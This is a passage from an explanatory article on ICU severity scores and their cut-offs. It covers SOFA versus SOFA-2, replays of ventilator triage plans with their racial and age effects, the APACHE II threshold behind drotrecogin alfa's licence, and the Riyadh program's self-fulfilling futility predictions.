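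Even if SOFA and SOFA-2 have similar AUROCs, a patient with 11 points on one may not have 11 on the other. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* notes that earlier reports compared overall distributions without following how individual patients' scores changed, and that the clinical meaning of the differences was uncertain. *An exploratory study evaluating the predictive capacity of the CALLY index* cites evidence that the two versions have comparable distributions in patients with sepsis. This suggests that similar numbers of patients score above a given cut-off on each version, but not that they are the same patients.

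Switching to SOFA-2 can move patients between bands even if the distribution of scores stays the same. For example, if a band starts at 11 points, 100 patients have 10 on the old score and 100 have 11, SOFA-2 could add a point for 30 of the first group and subtract one for 30 of the second. There would still be 100 patients at each value, but 60 would be in a different band. Similarly, a patient could meet the standard definition of sepsis, which requires an infection and a rise of at least 2 SOFA points, on one version but not the other.

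A hospital also cannot take new cut-offs directly from the original SOFA-2 results. As Helleberg and colleagues note, these concern death in the ICU, which depends partly on when units discharge their patients and leaves out deaths after discharge. A cut-off for a 30% risk of death within 30 days would need different data. The original study also did not check whether a given score carries the same risk on different days of a stay, so a cut-off for the first day may not suit the seventh. *An exploratory study evaluating the predictive capacity of the CALLY index* tested both versions in the same patients with septic shock and found that SOFA-2 was more strongly associated with death within 28 days. This does not show that a given score carries the same risk on both versions, so a hospital that switches should check its old cut-offs before keeping them.

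### What researchers have to report

The *TRIPOD+AI checklist for the reporting of prediction model studies*, from a 2024 guideline, requires developers to give "details and rationale for any classification and how the thresholds were identified". They must also describe any method they used to balance deaths and survivors, and any recalibration that followed. Researchers who test an existing model must describe any updates and report how the updated model performed.

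Full compliance would have made several of these studies easier to judge. Weng and colleagues would have had to explain how they derived their band edges from the distribution of scores, and Miguel-Medina and colleagues how they chose 5% and 15%. But the item on cut-offs applies only to studies that develop a model, so a team testing existing bands in a new hospital need not justify them again. Developers can also satisfy the item by stating that the cut-off maximised the Youden index. No item requires studies to report how many false alarms the cut-off equates to one missed death. Readers can calculate this as (1 − t) / t, where t is the cut-off expressed as a predicted risk, but the result is reliable only if the study also shows that predictions near t are calibrated.

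## What replays of crisis triage rules show

Most published bands have no action attached, but those in crisis standards of care do. When ventilators or ICU beds run short, hospitals following these standards use a patient's band to help decide who gets life support, who goes without and who has to give it up. Most American plans rank patients by SOFA, although its designers meant it to describe organ failure. Hospitals have almost never had to follow these plans, so researchers test them by applying the rules retrospectively to patients who received treatment.

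### From a SOFA score to a place in the queue

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) sort adults into three tiers. Patients with a SOFA score of 7 or less come first (red), those with 8 to 11 second (yellow) and those with 12 or more last (blue). Red therefore marks the highest priority, not the greatest danger. If a tier has more patients than ventilators, a lottery decides who gets one. Staff recalculate the score after two days, after five and then every two days, and a patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to someone else.

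The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) adds points for SOFA to points for other illnesses. In the April 2020 version, the points were:

| Points | SOFA score | Underlying conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 6 | – |
| 2 | 6 to 9 | death likely within five years |
| 3 | 10 to 12 | – |
| 4 | above 12 | death likely within one year |

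In *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) report that a total of 1 or 2 points put a patient in the highest priority group, 3 to 5 in the intermediate group and 6 to 8 in the lowest. SOFA gives at most 4 points, so it alone could not put anyone in the lowest group. To be placed there, a patient needed a SOFA score of at least 6 if they were likely to die within a year anyway, or above 12 if they were likely to die within five years. A previously healthy 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 13 would therefore be in the last tier in New York but in the middle group in Massachusetts.

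Other pairs of plans also disagree. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two plans to ICU patients without COVID-19. One plan put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest tier and the other put 8.9%, and these were largely different patients.

Neither state fixes in advance which tiers get treatment. In Massachusetts, hospitals decide this repeatedly as supplies change, so the tier edge used as the cut-off depends on capacity.

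### Running a rule on patients who had treatment

A replay uses the records of patients who needed life support when there was enough for everyone. Researchers calculate the score a triage team would have seen for each patient, then compare the resulting order of priority with who lived and who died. Because all these patients were treated, their records show who could survive with treatment, which is what triage plans are meant to predict. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating crisis triage* that nobody could ethically test rationing on real patients, which leaves simulation as the way to compare plans.

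Small replays can mislead. Adeniji and Cusack (2011), in *The Simple Triage Scoring System (STSS) successfully predicts mortality*, looked back at 62 adults with H1N1 influenza in an English hospital. A protocol the British health department had recommended would have kept five of them out of intensive care, one for a SOFA score above 11 and the others for chronic illnesses on its list. All five survived, but this is weak evidence against the protocol because only three of the 62 patients died. Five patients drawn at random would all have survived about 77% of the time.

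### Tiers that hardly sort

*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) tested the New York tiers on 7,660 patients admitted to 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022. Every patient needed a ventilator, drugs to raise blood pressure or oxygen for severe lung failure. The researchers drew the sample so that 90% of admissions were positive for COVID-19, to imitate a severe surge.

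Hermsen and colleagues studied 16,711 episodes of life support. Many patients had more than one episode because they came off life support and later needed it again. For each episode, the researchers added up the worst SOFA values from the 48 hours before it began. They counted death in the ICU or transfer to hospice as the bad outcome. They fitted three models at 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and tested them at 10 hospitals in and around St. Louis. The table gives the AUROC of each model.

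| Model | Chicago area (development) | St. Louis area (validation) |
|---|---|---|
| New York tiers | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SOFA score | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| SOFA score plus age | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The abstract gives 0.66 as the validation result for SOFA plus age, but that is the Chicago figure.

In the St. Louis area, the tiers ranked patients about as well as chance. One reason is that 77% of episodes fell in the top tier, 21% in the second and only 1.7% in the last. Two episodes picked at random would share a tier 64% of the time, and hospitals would then need a lottery to choose between them. If the hospitals could have supported only half of the patients, every place would have gone to the top tier, and about a third of that tier would still have gone without support. Finer bands would not have helped much, since the full SOFA score had an AUC of only 0.54.

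The original SOFA did far better in the study that introduced SOFA-2, with an AUROC of 0.77. The difference probably lies in who was scored and when. Ordinary ICU patients range from mildly to severely ill, while everyone in the Midwestern sample was ill enough to need life support. Starting life support also raises the SOFA score, and a triage team has to decide before that happens.

The SOFA model's predictions were also badly wrong for the youngest and oldest patients, even after Hermsen and colleagues had adjusted the model to the death rate in the St. Louis area. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. It predicted that 14% of those over 80 would die, but 31% did. The younger group had the higher average SOFA score (6.25 compared with 5.30), so a queue ordered by SOFA would, on average, have placed them behind the older group, who were six times as likely to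 die.

The model with age ranks patients by this sum, with the lowest first:

priority score = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

In this score, ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. The 72-year-old woman with pneumonia, whose SOFA score was 4 before she needed norepinephrine, gets 0.26 × 54 + 4, or 18.0. A 40-year-old with a SOFA score of 12 gets 17.7. Their scores are nearly equal, although New York's rule puts her in the first tier and the 40-year-old in the last.

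An AUROC of 0.62 is still poor, but it is harder to interpret because the analysis counted episodes rather than patients. The 1,524 deaths and hospice transfers in the St. Louis area followed 14% of episodes but affected 38% of patients. Someone who came off a ventilator and died during a second episode counts once as a survivor and once as a death. Hermsen and colleagues got similar results when they used only the first episode of each hospital stay, so counting episodes does not explain why SOFA performed so poorly.

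### Pushed over the edge of a tier

A score can overstate one group's risk even when that group's scores look ordinary. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, applied three triage plans to 111,885 hospital stays of Black and White patients in the American eICU-CRD database. They used the worst SOFA values from the day before and the day after ICU admission. The Pennsylvania and Maryland plans also count chronic illness, which the main analysis left out.

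| Plan | SOFA score for the top tier | Deaths among White patients in the top tier | Deaths among Black patients in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 5 or less | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| New York | 7 or less | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Maryland | 8 or less | 5.7% | 4.6% |

Within the same tier, Black patients were more likely to survive than White patients. Checking only how many patients were in each tier, without counting deaths, would have shown almost no difference between the two groups. Pennsylvania's top tier, for example, held 68.0% of White patients and 66.9% of Black patients.

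Creatinine, the blood measure behind SOFA's kidney points, may be part of the cause. It is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with equal kidney function. Chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black patients, also raises it, and SOFA does not distinguish this from sudden kidney failure. At the same kidney score, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death. Kidney points cannot be the full explanation, because the blood-clotting points erred in the other direction.

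Suppose two patients have the same chance of survival, but a chronically high creatinine gives one of them an extra point. Under New York's rule, the extra point makes no difference if their scores are 3 and 4, but if their scores are 7 and 8, it puts the higher-scoring patient in the second tier. When only the first tier gets ventilators, that patient doesn't get one. The harm from a small bias therefore depends on how many patients have scores just below the cut-off.

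Miller and colleagues estimated the harm by raising the cut-off for Black patients until those who qualified died as often as the White patients who qualified, after adjusting for differences between hospitals. This took 2 points. If a shortage limited treatment to the top tier, a further 15.6% of Black patients would qualify with this change under Pennsylvania's plan, 9.0% under New York's and 6.5% under Maryland's. The same 2-point change has the largest effect in Pennsylvania because its cut-off falls where scores are most common.

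These shares are probably too high, because they come from matching the average death rates of everyone who qualifies, while moving a cut-off affects only the patients next to it. In the published counts, 9.4% of Black patients and 11.1% of White patients with 6 or 7 points, just outside Pennsylvania's top tier, died. Among White patients with 8 points, 16.6% died. By a rough estimate based on that increase among White patients, the racial gap at the cut-off is equivalent to about half a point, before any adjustment for hospital. At 9 to 11 points, Black patients died slightly more often than White patients (26.2% compared with 23.8%), although chance could explain that difference.

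Treatment can also move a patient across a cut-off. Norepinephrine raises the SOFA score of the woman with pneumonia from 4 to 6, which keeps her in New York's first tier but drops her to Pennsylvania's second.

Massachusetts tried to correct the score itself. Its April 2020 guidance told triage staff not to count long-standing impairments that do not affect short-term survival. A speech disability, for instance, can add points by making a patient seem less conscious. In October 2020, the state's Department of Public Health modified SOFA to reduce the effect of chronic kidney disease and stopped counting conditions likely to cause death only after the first year.

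### Simulated shortages

Riviello and colleagues analyzed scores that nurses at six Boston-area hospitals gave ICU patients during a real emergency, in April and May 2020. The nurses used the Massachusetts plan in case ventilators ran out, but they never did. Of the 498 patients with complete scores, 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) fell in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%). This result is fragile, because moving a single Black patient out of that group would probably have made it statistically insignificant. The comparison with White patients alone was not significant.

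The score predicted death in hospital about equally well for Black patients (AUROC 0.76) and White patients (0.78), so this need not be the kind of error that Miller and colleagues found. Black patients may simply have been sicker, since 72% of them had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients. Even when a score is accurate, a group that arrives in worse condition gets fewer ventilators. Riviello and colleagues argue that if racism contributed to that condition, the plan would add to the effects of racism.

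They then simulated two shortages among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators. They assumed that anyone refused a ventilator would die, and counted the refused patients who had in fact survived as excess deaths.

| Who gets a ventilator | Patients refused | Excess deaths under the plan | Excess deaths under a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest priority group only | 140 | 76 | 88 |
| Highest and intermediate groups | 30 | 8 | 23 |

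The plan did better than the lottery in both shortages, though chance could explain the difference in the severe one. The lottery figures are inconsistent. Under a lottery, the share of refused patients who would have survived should be the same however many ventilators are missing, but it is 63% (88 of 140) in the severe shortage and 77% (23 of 30) in the milder one. At 63%, a lottery would bring 19 excess deaths in the milder shortage, still more than twice the plan's 8.

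In the severe shortage, the plan caused excess deaths among 18 of 41 Black patients (44%) and 58 of 203 other patients (29%). In the milder shortage, it caused 2 and 6 excess deaths in the same groups, too few to compare. The lottery did not consistently reduce excess deaths in any racial group, so the simulation is not clear evidence that a lottery would have protected Black patients.

The simulation above makes only one decision per patient, whereas New York's rule requires repeated reassessment. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) included the reassessments, using the records of 674 patients on ventilators in one New York City hospital system in spring 2020. The simulated crisis began when demand passed 250 ventilators, 95% of the system's pre-pandemic stock, and lasted 15 days. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times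 because the lottery results vary from run to run.

On average, the rule refused or withdrew ventilators from 164 patients in the simulation. In reality, 44% of these patients had survived, compared with 35% of the newly intubated patients who were given a ventilator taken from another patient in the simulation. The difference could be due to chance, but the rule was meant to favour patients who were much more likely to survive. About 41% of all 674 patients survived, so choosing patients at random would have denied ventilators to about as many survivors.

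Nearly all of these losses came at reassessment. The lowest tier mixed patients in severe organ failure with patients who had only moderate or low scores but had not improved after a week or more on the ventilator. This second group made up 45% of the patients who lost a ventilator, and 61% of the group had survived. When Walsh and colleagues divided the lowest tier by current SOFA score, more patients lost a ventilator (188), but only 25% of them had survived, so about 47 survivors lost one instead of 73. The researchers designed and tested this change on the same patients, so it may work less well for others.

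### What treated patients cannot reveal

None of the hospitals that Hermsen and Riviello studied activated a crisis plan, and Miller's data predate the pandemic. Walsh and colleagues mention one actual case of ventilator rationing in New York City in spring 2020. The records therefore show how patients fared with treatment, but not how they would have fared without it.

A ventilator saves a life only if the patient would survive with it and die without it. A plan that ranks patients by chance of survival puts those with low scores first, but they may do well partly because some of them would have recovered on a simple oxygen mask. Riviello and colleagues assume that every refused patient would die. They defend this by noting that doctors were then using ventilators only after other treatments had failed. *Simulating crisis triage* describes a check which assumes that, of the patients who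 would have survived with a ventilator but are refused one, only 70% or 90% die. It covers eight allocation methods, but the results are not yet published.

Some recorded deaths also follow decisions by doctors and families to stop life support because they expect the patient to die, and Hermsen and colleagues count a move to hospice as a death. If families and doctors stop treatment sooner for older patients, part of the 31% death rate among the over-80s reflects those choices rather than what treatment could have achieved.

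A real triage team would also have information that is missing from a replay. In the New York simulation, 31% of patients in the top tier at intubation had no recorded values for at least three of the six SOFA components. The researchers scored each missing value as normal, and only 20% of these patients survived. A doctor at the bedside might have seen how ill they were. Massachusetts allows such judgement by letting triage officers estimate missing values. But care in a real crisis would probably be worse, with exhausted staff and less equipment, so the death rate at each score could be higher than in any of these studies.

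### Whether to count age

Hermsen and colleagues conclude that triage plans should include age because doing so would save more lives. They add that leaving age out disadvantages younger patients, since SOFA alone gives them a lower priority than their chances of survival justify. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* supports including age with a simulation of 3,707 admissions to a New York hospital system. With one bed for every two patients, ranking by age bands saved about 29 lives per 1,000 patients, compared with 13 for New York's plan and 8.5 for Maryland's. These figures appear to be gains over a lottery, since the beds alone would save far more people.

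Many states dropped age or gave it less weight after the federal Office for Civil Rights warned in 2020 against using stereotypes or judgements of a person's worth based on age or disability to deny care. Hermsen and colleagues reply that this guidance was not binding and that no court has tested it. They also cite rules under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which let a programme use age in place of another characteristic if the programme needs to measure that characteristic, age reasonably approximates it, and measuring it directly for each person is impractical. In their view, short-term survival meets all three conditions.

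Opponents can dispute the last condition, because doctors can examine each patient. Massachusetts stopped using age to break ties and turned to individual medical evidence instead, according to the Center for Public Representation's *CPR and Coalition Partners Secure Important Changes in Massachusetts’ Crisis Standards*. The Center had campaigned for the change. In Britain, *Human rights and COVID-19 triage* likewise calls for individual decisions and treats age cut-offs for critical care as unlawful direct discrimination. But none of these replays measured how well doctors' individual judgements predict survival, and Riviello and colleagues warn that bedside judgements can introduce biases of their own.

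Triage rules can use frailty, a measure of a patient's condition, instead of age. British guidance used a frailty scale for triage but limited it to older patients after objections on behalf of disabled people. *Frailty Triage* sets out the objection that this still discriminates by age, because a rule can be ageist even if it disadvantages only some older people. The reply is again that prognosis differs. In a Canadian study of ICU patients, 36% of frail patients under 65 died within a year, compared with 59% of older frail patients.

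Hostiuc, Negoi and colleagues (2021), in *Age in the Time of COVID-19*, describe an argument for favouring the young that does not depend on predicting survival. Everyone, on this view, has an equal right to reach an advanced age, so a young patient has a stronger claim than someone who has already reached it. They note that there are many counterarguments. Hermsen and colleagues use age only to predict survival.

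In practice, the two approaches could produce similar queues, so including SOFA in the new formula would do little to satisfy people who object to ranking patients by age. The middle half of SOFA scores in the St. Louis area ran from 4 to 7, a difference that counts for less than 12 years of age in the formula. A 45-year-old would rank ahead of a 75-year-old unless the younger patient's SOFA score was at least 8 points higher.

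Hermsen and colleagues' treatment of race shows that accuracy alone cannot settle the dispute. Their SOFA model predicted a death rate of 13.6% for Black patients in the St. Louis area, where 12.0% died, and adding age lowered the prediction only to 13.4%. Adding race could in theory correct the remaining overestimate. They reject this because it would openly rank one patient above another by race, and they point out that the law allows much wider use of age. They would rather weight SOFA's components separately or replace SOFA altogether. If a better measure of illness captured more of what age now predicts, a plan could give age less weight without losing as many lives.

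## Two case histories: a drug licence and predictions of futility

Hospitals rarely use their triage plans, but for ten years doctors used an APACHE II cut-off to choose patients for a sepsis drug, drotrecogin alfa. Its US licence gave a score of 25 or more as an example of how to identify patients ill enough to treat. In 1994, a London intensive care doctor proposed using daily APACHE II scores to help decide when to stop treatment. Both cases are well documented because people disputed them. They can show how a cut-off goes wrong, but not how often, because cut-offs that work attract less attention.

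### A drug for the sicker half

Drotrecogin alfa is a manufactured form of activated protein C, which the body uses to limit clotting and inflammation. In severe sepsis, an infection that has made at least one organ fail, small clots can cut off the blood supply to tissues. Patients often have too little activated protein C, so replacing it seemed promising, although bleeding was the main danger.

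The PROWESS trial randomly assigned 1,690 patients with severe sepsis to a four-day infusion of the drug or a placebo. *Role of human recombinant activated protein C and low dose corticosteroid therapy* (Shukla and Awasthi, 2010) reports that after 28 days, 24.7% of the patients on the drug had died, compared with 30.8% of those on placebo. That is one death prevented for every 16 patients treated. Serious bleeding affected 3.5% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo.

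Almost all of the benefit appeared in the half of the patients with an APACHE II score of 25 or more. In that group, 30.9% died on the drug and 43.7% on placebo. Below 25, the figures were 18.8% and 19.0%. If the drug had prevented about a fifth of deaths in both groups, it would have saved roughly 4 lives per 100 patients in the lower group instead of 0.2.

Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) split evenly on whether to approve the drug. The agency approved it in 2001 for adults with severe sepsis and a high risk of death, and required the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, to test it in patients at lower risk.

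European regulators approved drotrecogin alfa in 2002 for severe sepsis with multiple organ failure. They preferred this criterion because APACHE II scores are hard to determine, according to Costa and Brophy (2007) in *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) in severe sepsis*. Vincent co-wrote the PROWESS report and believed in the drug, but in *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence Based?* (2006) he also doubted that the score was the best way to choose patients. He objected that nobody had validated it for this purpose, that different people calculate it differently, and that it includes age. For example, if two patients each get 20 points from their measurements, a 40-year-old stays at 20 but a 75-year-old reaches 26, so only the older patient qualifies.

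Small differences in recording can have the same effect. APACHE II gives no points for a lowest mean blood pressure of 71 but 2 points for 68. If a nurse writes down 71 and a monitor records a brief dip to 68, the same patient can score 24 on paper and 26 on the computer. Many patients with severe sepsis score close enough to 25 for such a difference to move them across it. *The use of intensive care information systems alters outcome prediction* (1998) reports a pilot study of this problem in 50 patients.

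The two licences also covered different patients. In PROWESS, 48% of patients had a score of at least 25, but about 75% had at least two failing organs. Costa and Brophy note that 45.6% of the higher-scoring patients on the drug were alive after 30 months, compared with 33.8% on placebo. Among patients with two or more failing organs, the drug had no statistically significant long-term benefit. The choice of criterion affected whether the drug, at about $9,700 per patient, seemed worth buying. Costa and Brophy estimate a 93% probability that it cost no more than $50,000 per year of life gained for patients with a score of 25 or more, but a 52% probability for those with multiple organ failure.

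### The trial of patients at lower risk

ADDRESS, the trial the FDA had required, was meant to include about 11,400 patients. Its safety board recommended stopping it after 2,640 because the drug was unlikely to show a benefit. By day 28, 18.5% of patients on the drug and 17.0% on placebo had died, a difference that chance could explain. Serious bleeding was again more common on the drug (3.9% compared with 2.2%).

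Although ADDRESS was a trial of lower-risk patients, 324 of them had scores of 25 or more. Hospitals could enrol patients whom their own country's licence did not cover, and someone with a single failing organ could qualify at any score. Wiedermann and Kaneider (2005), in *A meta-analysis of controlled trials of recombinant human activated protein C therapy*, compared these patients with those in PROWESS:

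| Trial and APACHE II score | Patients | Died on the drug | Died on placebo | Difference per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROWESS, 25 or more | 817 | 30.9% | 43.7% | 12.8 fewer deaths |
| PROWESS, below 25 | 873 | 18.8% | 19.0% | 0.2 fewer |
| ADDRESS, 25 or more | 324 | 29.7% | 24.5% | 5.2 more |
| ADDRESS, below 25 | 2,315 | 16.8% | 16.0% | 0.8 more |

The 324 patients are too few to show that the drug was harmful, because their results are compatible with anything from 15% fewer deaths to 74% more. But if the drug had the same relative effect in both trials on patients scoring above 25, chance would produce a gap this large between the trials' results only about once in 200.

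Among patients on placebo with scores of 25 or more, death was almost twice as common in PROWESS as in ADDRESS. The same cut-off therefore selected people at very different risk, which may partly explain the gap. Lilly also had to add a warning to the label that patients with one failing organ and recent surgery "may not be at high risk of death irrespective of APACHE ...". In ADDRESS, 20.7% of such patients given the drug died, compared with 14.1% of those given placebo.

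Combining the trials did not settle whether the drug reduced deaths among patients scoring above 25. Wiedermann and Kaneider assumed that the drug had a single true effect and found 20% fewer deaths, with a plausible range of 6% to 32% fewer. Costa and Brophy allowed the effect to differ between trials and found 10% fewer deaths, with a range from 46% fewer to 49% more. The second method is safer when two trials disagree this much.

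### Inexperience or chance

The drug's defenders blamed the hospitals' inexperience. In *Influence of enrollment sequence effect on observed outcomes*, Laterre, Macias and colleagues (2008), some of whom worked for Lilly, looked at the order in which each hospital enrolled its patients. Among the first patients at each hospital in ADDRESS, 22.3% of those on the drug died, compared with 14.5% of those on placebo. Among later patients, the rates were almost equal. Hospitals also started treatment sooner as they gained experience, and fewer of their patients on the drug bled. Many hospitals in ADDRESS enrolled only a few patients each, so early patients made up a larger share of the trial than they had in PROWESS.

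This explanation accounts for only part of the pattern. Between each hospital's first four patients and those after its twelfth, mortality fell from 20.1% to 14.8% on the drug but rose from 15.5% to 21.5% on placebo. Practice with the drug cannot explain the rise, because the placebo patients never received it. Among patients with APACHE II scores of 25 or more, the change seemed to come entirely from the placebo group, whose scores had not risen. Chance is at least as good an explanation as practice.

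Critics thought the original subgroup result could be a chance finding. Costa and Brophy point to the many subgroup analyses of PROWESS, which appeared in 14 publications. If researchers test an ineffective drug in 20 separate subgroups, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will look statistically significant.

That argument needs care, because the result for scores above 25 was far stronger than the usual standard for significance. A useless drug would produce a result that strong by chance in about 2 of 10,000 trials. But PROWESS only weakly supported the claim that the drug worked better in sicker patients, and the licence depended on that claim. Laterre and colleagues compared the drug's effect across four ranges of APACHE II score and found differences that chance alone would produce 9% of the time. Costa and Brophy also cite an analysis that found no survival advantage at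 hospital discharge for scores of 30 or more, so the benefit did not clearly grow with severity.

According to Shukla and Awasthi, international sepsis guidelines responded by suggesting the drug for patients at high risk, most of whom would have a score of 25 or more or multiple organ failure. They advised against it for patients at low risk, most of whom would score below 20 or have one failing organ. Doctors had to use their own judgement for a patient with several failing organs and a score below 25.

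A further trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, selected patients by condition instead of score. All 1,697 had septic shock and needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure. After 28 days, 26.4% of those on drotrecogin alfa had died, compared with 24.2% on placebo. Lilly withdrew the drug in October 2011. The trial does not strictly rule out a benefit for patients as ill as the higher-scoring group in PROWESS, whose mortality on placebo was 43.7%. But after the drug had been on the market for ten years, the case for treating such patients still rested on that subgroup's results.

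In both trials, placebo patients above the cut-off of 25 died more often than those below it, but the cut-off did not reliably identify which patients the drug would help. A hospital could have confirmed the difference in risk from its own records every year, whereas finding out whether the drug's effect differed required randomised trials on both sides of the cut-off.

### A program that predicted death

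The Riyadh Intensive Care Program used APACHE II for the opposite purpose, to identify patients whom treatment could no longer save. Chang, Jacobs and Lee developed the program at a military hospital in Saudi Arabia and described it in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis* (1988). The program recalculates the score every day and raises it by up to 10%, depending on how many organs have failed and for how long. A patient who scores 33 and has had three organs fail that day gets an adjusted score of 33 × 1.08, or 35.6.

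The program predicts death in any of these situations:

- The adjusted score is above 35 on the first day.
- It is above 31 and up to 35 on the first day, and has not fallen by more than 2.5 points by the second.
- On a later day, it is above 27 and has risen by more than 2.5 points since the day before.
- It climbs more slowly but eventually passes 35.

Chang and colleagues derived these cut-offs from 100 patients, among whom nobody who met them survived. They then tested the program on the next 210 patients without letting its predictions influence treatment. It correctly predicted 37 of the 72 deaths and did not predict death for anyone who survived.

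Chang and colleagues estimated the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.43%. They used the "rule of three", by which an error that has not occurred in n cases probably has a true rate below 3/n, and took all 210 patients as n. But a family wants to know how often a patient predicted to die would survive, and only 37 patients had received that prediction. Using those 37 as n gives a limit of 3/37, or about 8%.

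The developers were more cautious about other hospitals. None of their own patients with a first-day score above 35 had survived, but 16% of such patients had survived in data from the American team that created APACHE II. The developers thought other units might need higher cut-offs and recommended at least a year of testing in each.

### The proposal at Guy's Hospital

In the best-known test, Atkinson and colleagues (1994, *Identification of futility in intensive care*) applied the program to 3,600 patients at Guy's Hospital in London. It predicted that 137 would die, and 131 of them died within 90 days of leaving hospital. Of the other six, two died later and four were alive with a good quality of life. The program identified only 23% of all deaths because its cut-offs were set high to avoid false predictions.

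The 137 patients accounted for 16.7% of the unit's spending. Atkinson and colleagues wrote that the program could indicate when further intensive care was futile, but that 1 in 20 of these patients would have survived with continued treatment. On their figures, a unit that stopped treatment at every prediction would lose one patient who would have survived for every 22 whose dying it shortened. With only 137 predictions, the true share of survivors could plausibly be as high as 9%. Stopping treatment would also have saved less than the 16.7% suggests. Half of the patients died within two days of the prediction anyway, so most of the bed-days saved would have come from those who lived longer, including the survivors.

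David Bihari, the unit's director, said on television in August 1994 that budget cuts would force him to use the program to identify patients "who should have their treatment stopped". The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed* reports that the hospital trust replied the same evening that he had no authority to do so and that the program was for audit only. In a letter printed as *Computers do not decide to stop life support*, Bihari answered that doctors and families would still make the decision and the program would only inform it. He accepted that one in 20 patients predicted to die would leave hospital alive. But he said that British units were already turning away perhaps one in four referred patients because they lacked beds, and that some of those turned away had reversible illnesses.

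A colleague at Guy's, in *Computerised predictions of mortality*, was prepared to accept such predictions under strict ethical guidelines, but only after proper scientific assessment. The results from other hospitals were much worse:

| Study | Patients | Predicted to die | Survivors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Riyadh | 210 | 37 | 0 |
| Atkinson and colleagues, London | 3,600 | 137 | 6 (4%) |
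| Hope and Plenderleith, Glasgow | 617 | 119 | 24 (20%) |

The last row comes from Hope and Plenderleith's *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program mortality prediction algorithm* (1995). All 24 survivors recovered well enough to go home, and Hope and Plenderleith ruled out using the program in decisions about treatment. Their "false-positive rate" of 5.2% is the share of all survivors whom the program had predicted to die, whereas the 4.4% from Guy's is the share of patients predicted to die who survived. The second measure is the relevant one for a decision to stop treatment, and in Glasgow it was 20%.

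A simpler version of the rules, without the adjustment for organ failure, had also made no false predictions in Riyadh. It did even worse when *Use of daily Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II scores* tested it on 3,350 admissions to four teaching-hospital ICUs. Of the 229 patients who scored above 35 at admission, 31% survived. Of the 230 whose score rose by more than 2 points to above 27, 52% survived. With cut-offs high enough to avoid false predictions, the rules identified too few deaths to be useful.

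Differences in scoring may explain part of this. Consciousness contributes heavily to the APACHE II score, and Chang and colleagues scored it leniently when they could not easily assess it. A unit that scored sedated patients as less conscious would put more of them over the same cut-offs. Glasgow's patients may also have differed in ways that the score does not capture.

### When a prediction causes the death

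In all of these studies, the false predictions came to light because patients went on receiving treatment. If a hospital stops treatment whenever the program predicts death, this evidence disappears. Suppose Glasgow had acted on its 119 predictions, and that everyone whose treatment stopped had died:

| Treatment after a prediction of death | Deaths among the 119 | Predictions that appear correct |
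|---|---|---|
| Continued for all | 95 | 80% |
| Stopped for half, chosen at random | 107 | 90% |
| Stopped for all | 119 | 100% |

The program's predictions are equally wrong about the patients in every row, but they look more accurate the more often doctors follow them, because they are self-fulfilling. An audit that compared predicted with actual deaths would find the cut-off in the last row perfect, and a developer who updated the program with these data would carry the 24 avoidable deaths into the next version's predictions.

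A milder form of the problem can occur even when nobody sees the program's output. Doctors stop treatment for patients who look hopeless, often because of the same failing organs that raise the score. Some of the deaths that seem to confirm a prediction may therefore result from the doctors' expectations. *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera, 2016) raises this concern about patients with bleeding inside the skull. At Guy's, more than six of the 137 patients might have survived if everyone had received full treatment.

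Chang and colleagues replied that doctors' decisions to stop treatment are just as self-fulfilling and harder to check. During their 1988 study, doctors in Riyadh used the program only once, to justify continuing treatment for a patient they had judged hopeless. The patient survived. That case proves that a judgement of "hopeless" can be wrong, and any one of the survivors at Guy's proves that the program's predictions were not certainties. But a single survivor is not enough to refute a claim that 95% will die, or to show that the program makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

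That requires counting both sets of predictions in the same patients. *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989) reports such a count from a unit where nobody acted on the predictions. When doctors and nurses predicted death, they were wrong in 7.7% to 16.7% of cases, while the program made no false predictions. Accepting only predictions of death made by both staff and the program also produced no errors, but identified only 20% of the deaths. Glasgow's results make it doubtful that the program would have kept its advantage elsewhere, though doctors in Glasgow might also have predicted poorly.

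An accurate cut-off can become outdated when treatment improves. Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, applied the program to 1,155 patients and found three false predictions of death in the later part of the series, possibly because the unit had changed its antibiotic policy. They could detect these errors only because the three patients had stayed on treatment. If the unit had stopped treatment at the cut-off, the patients would have died despite the better antibiotics, and the predictions would have appeared correct.

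## What audits of hospital warning systems show about cut-offs

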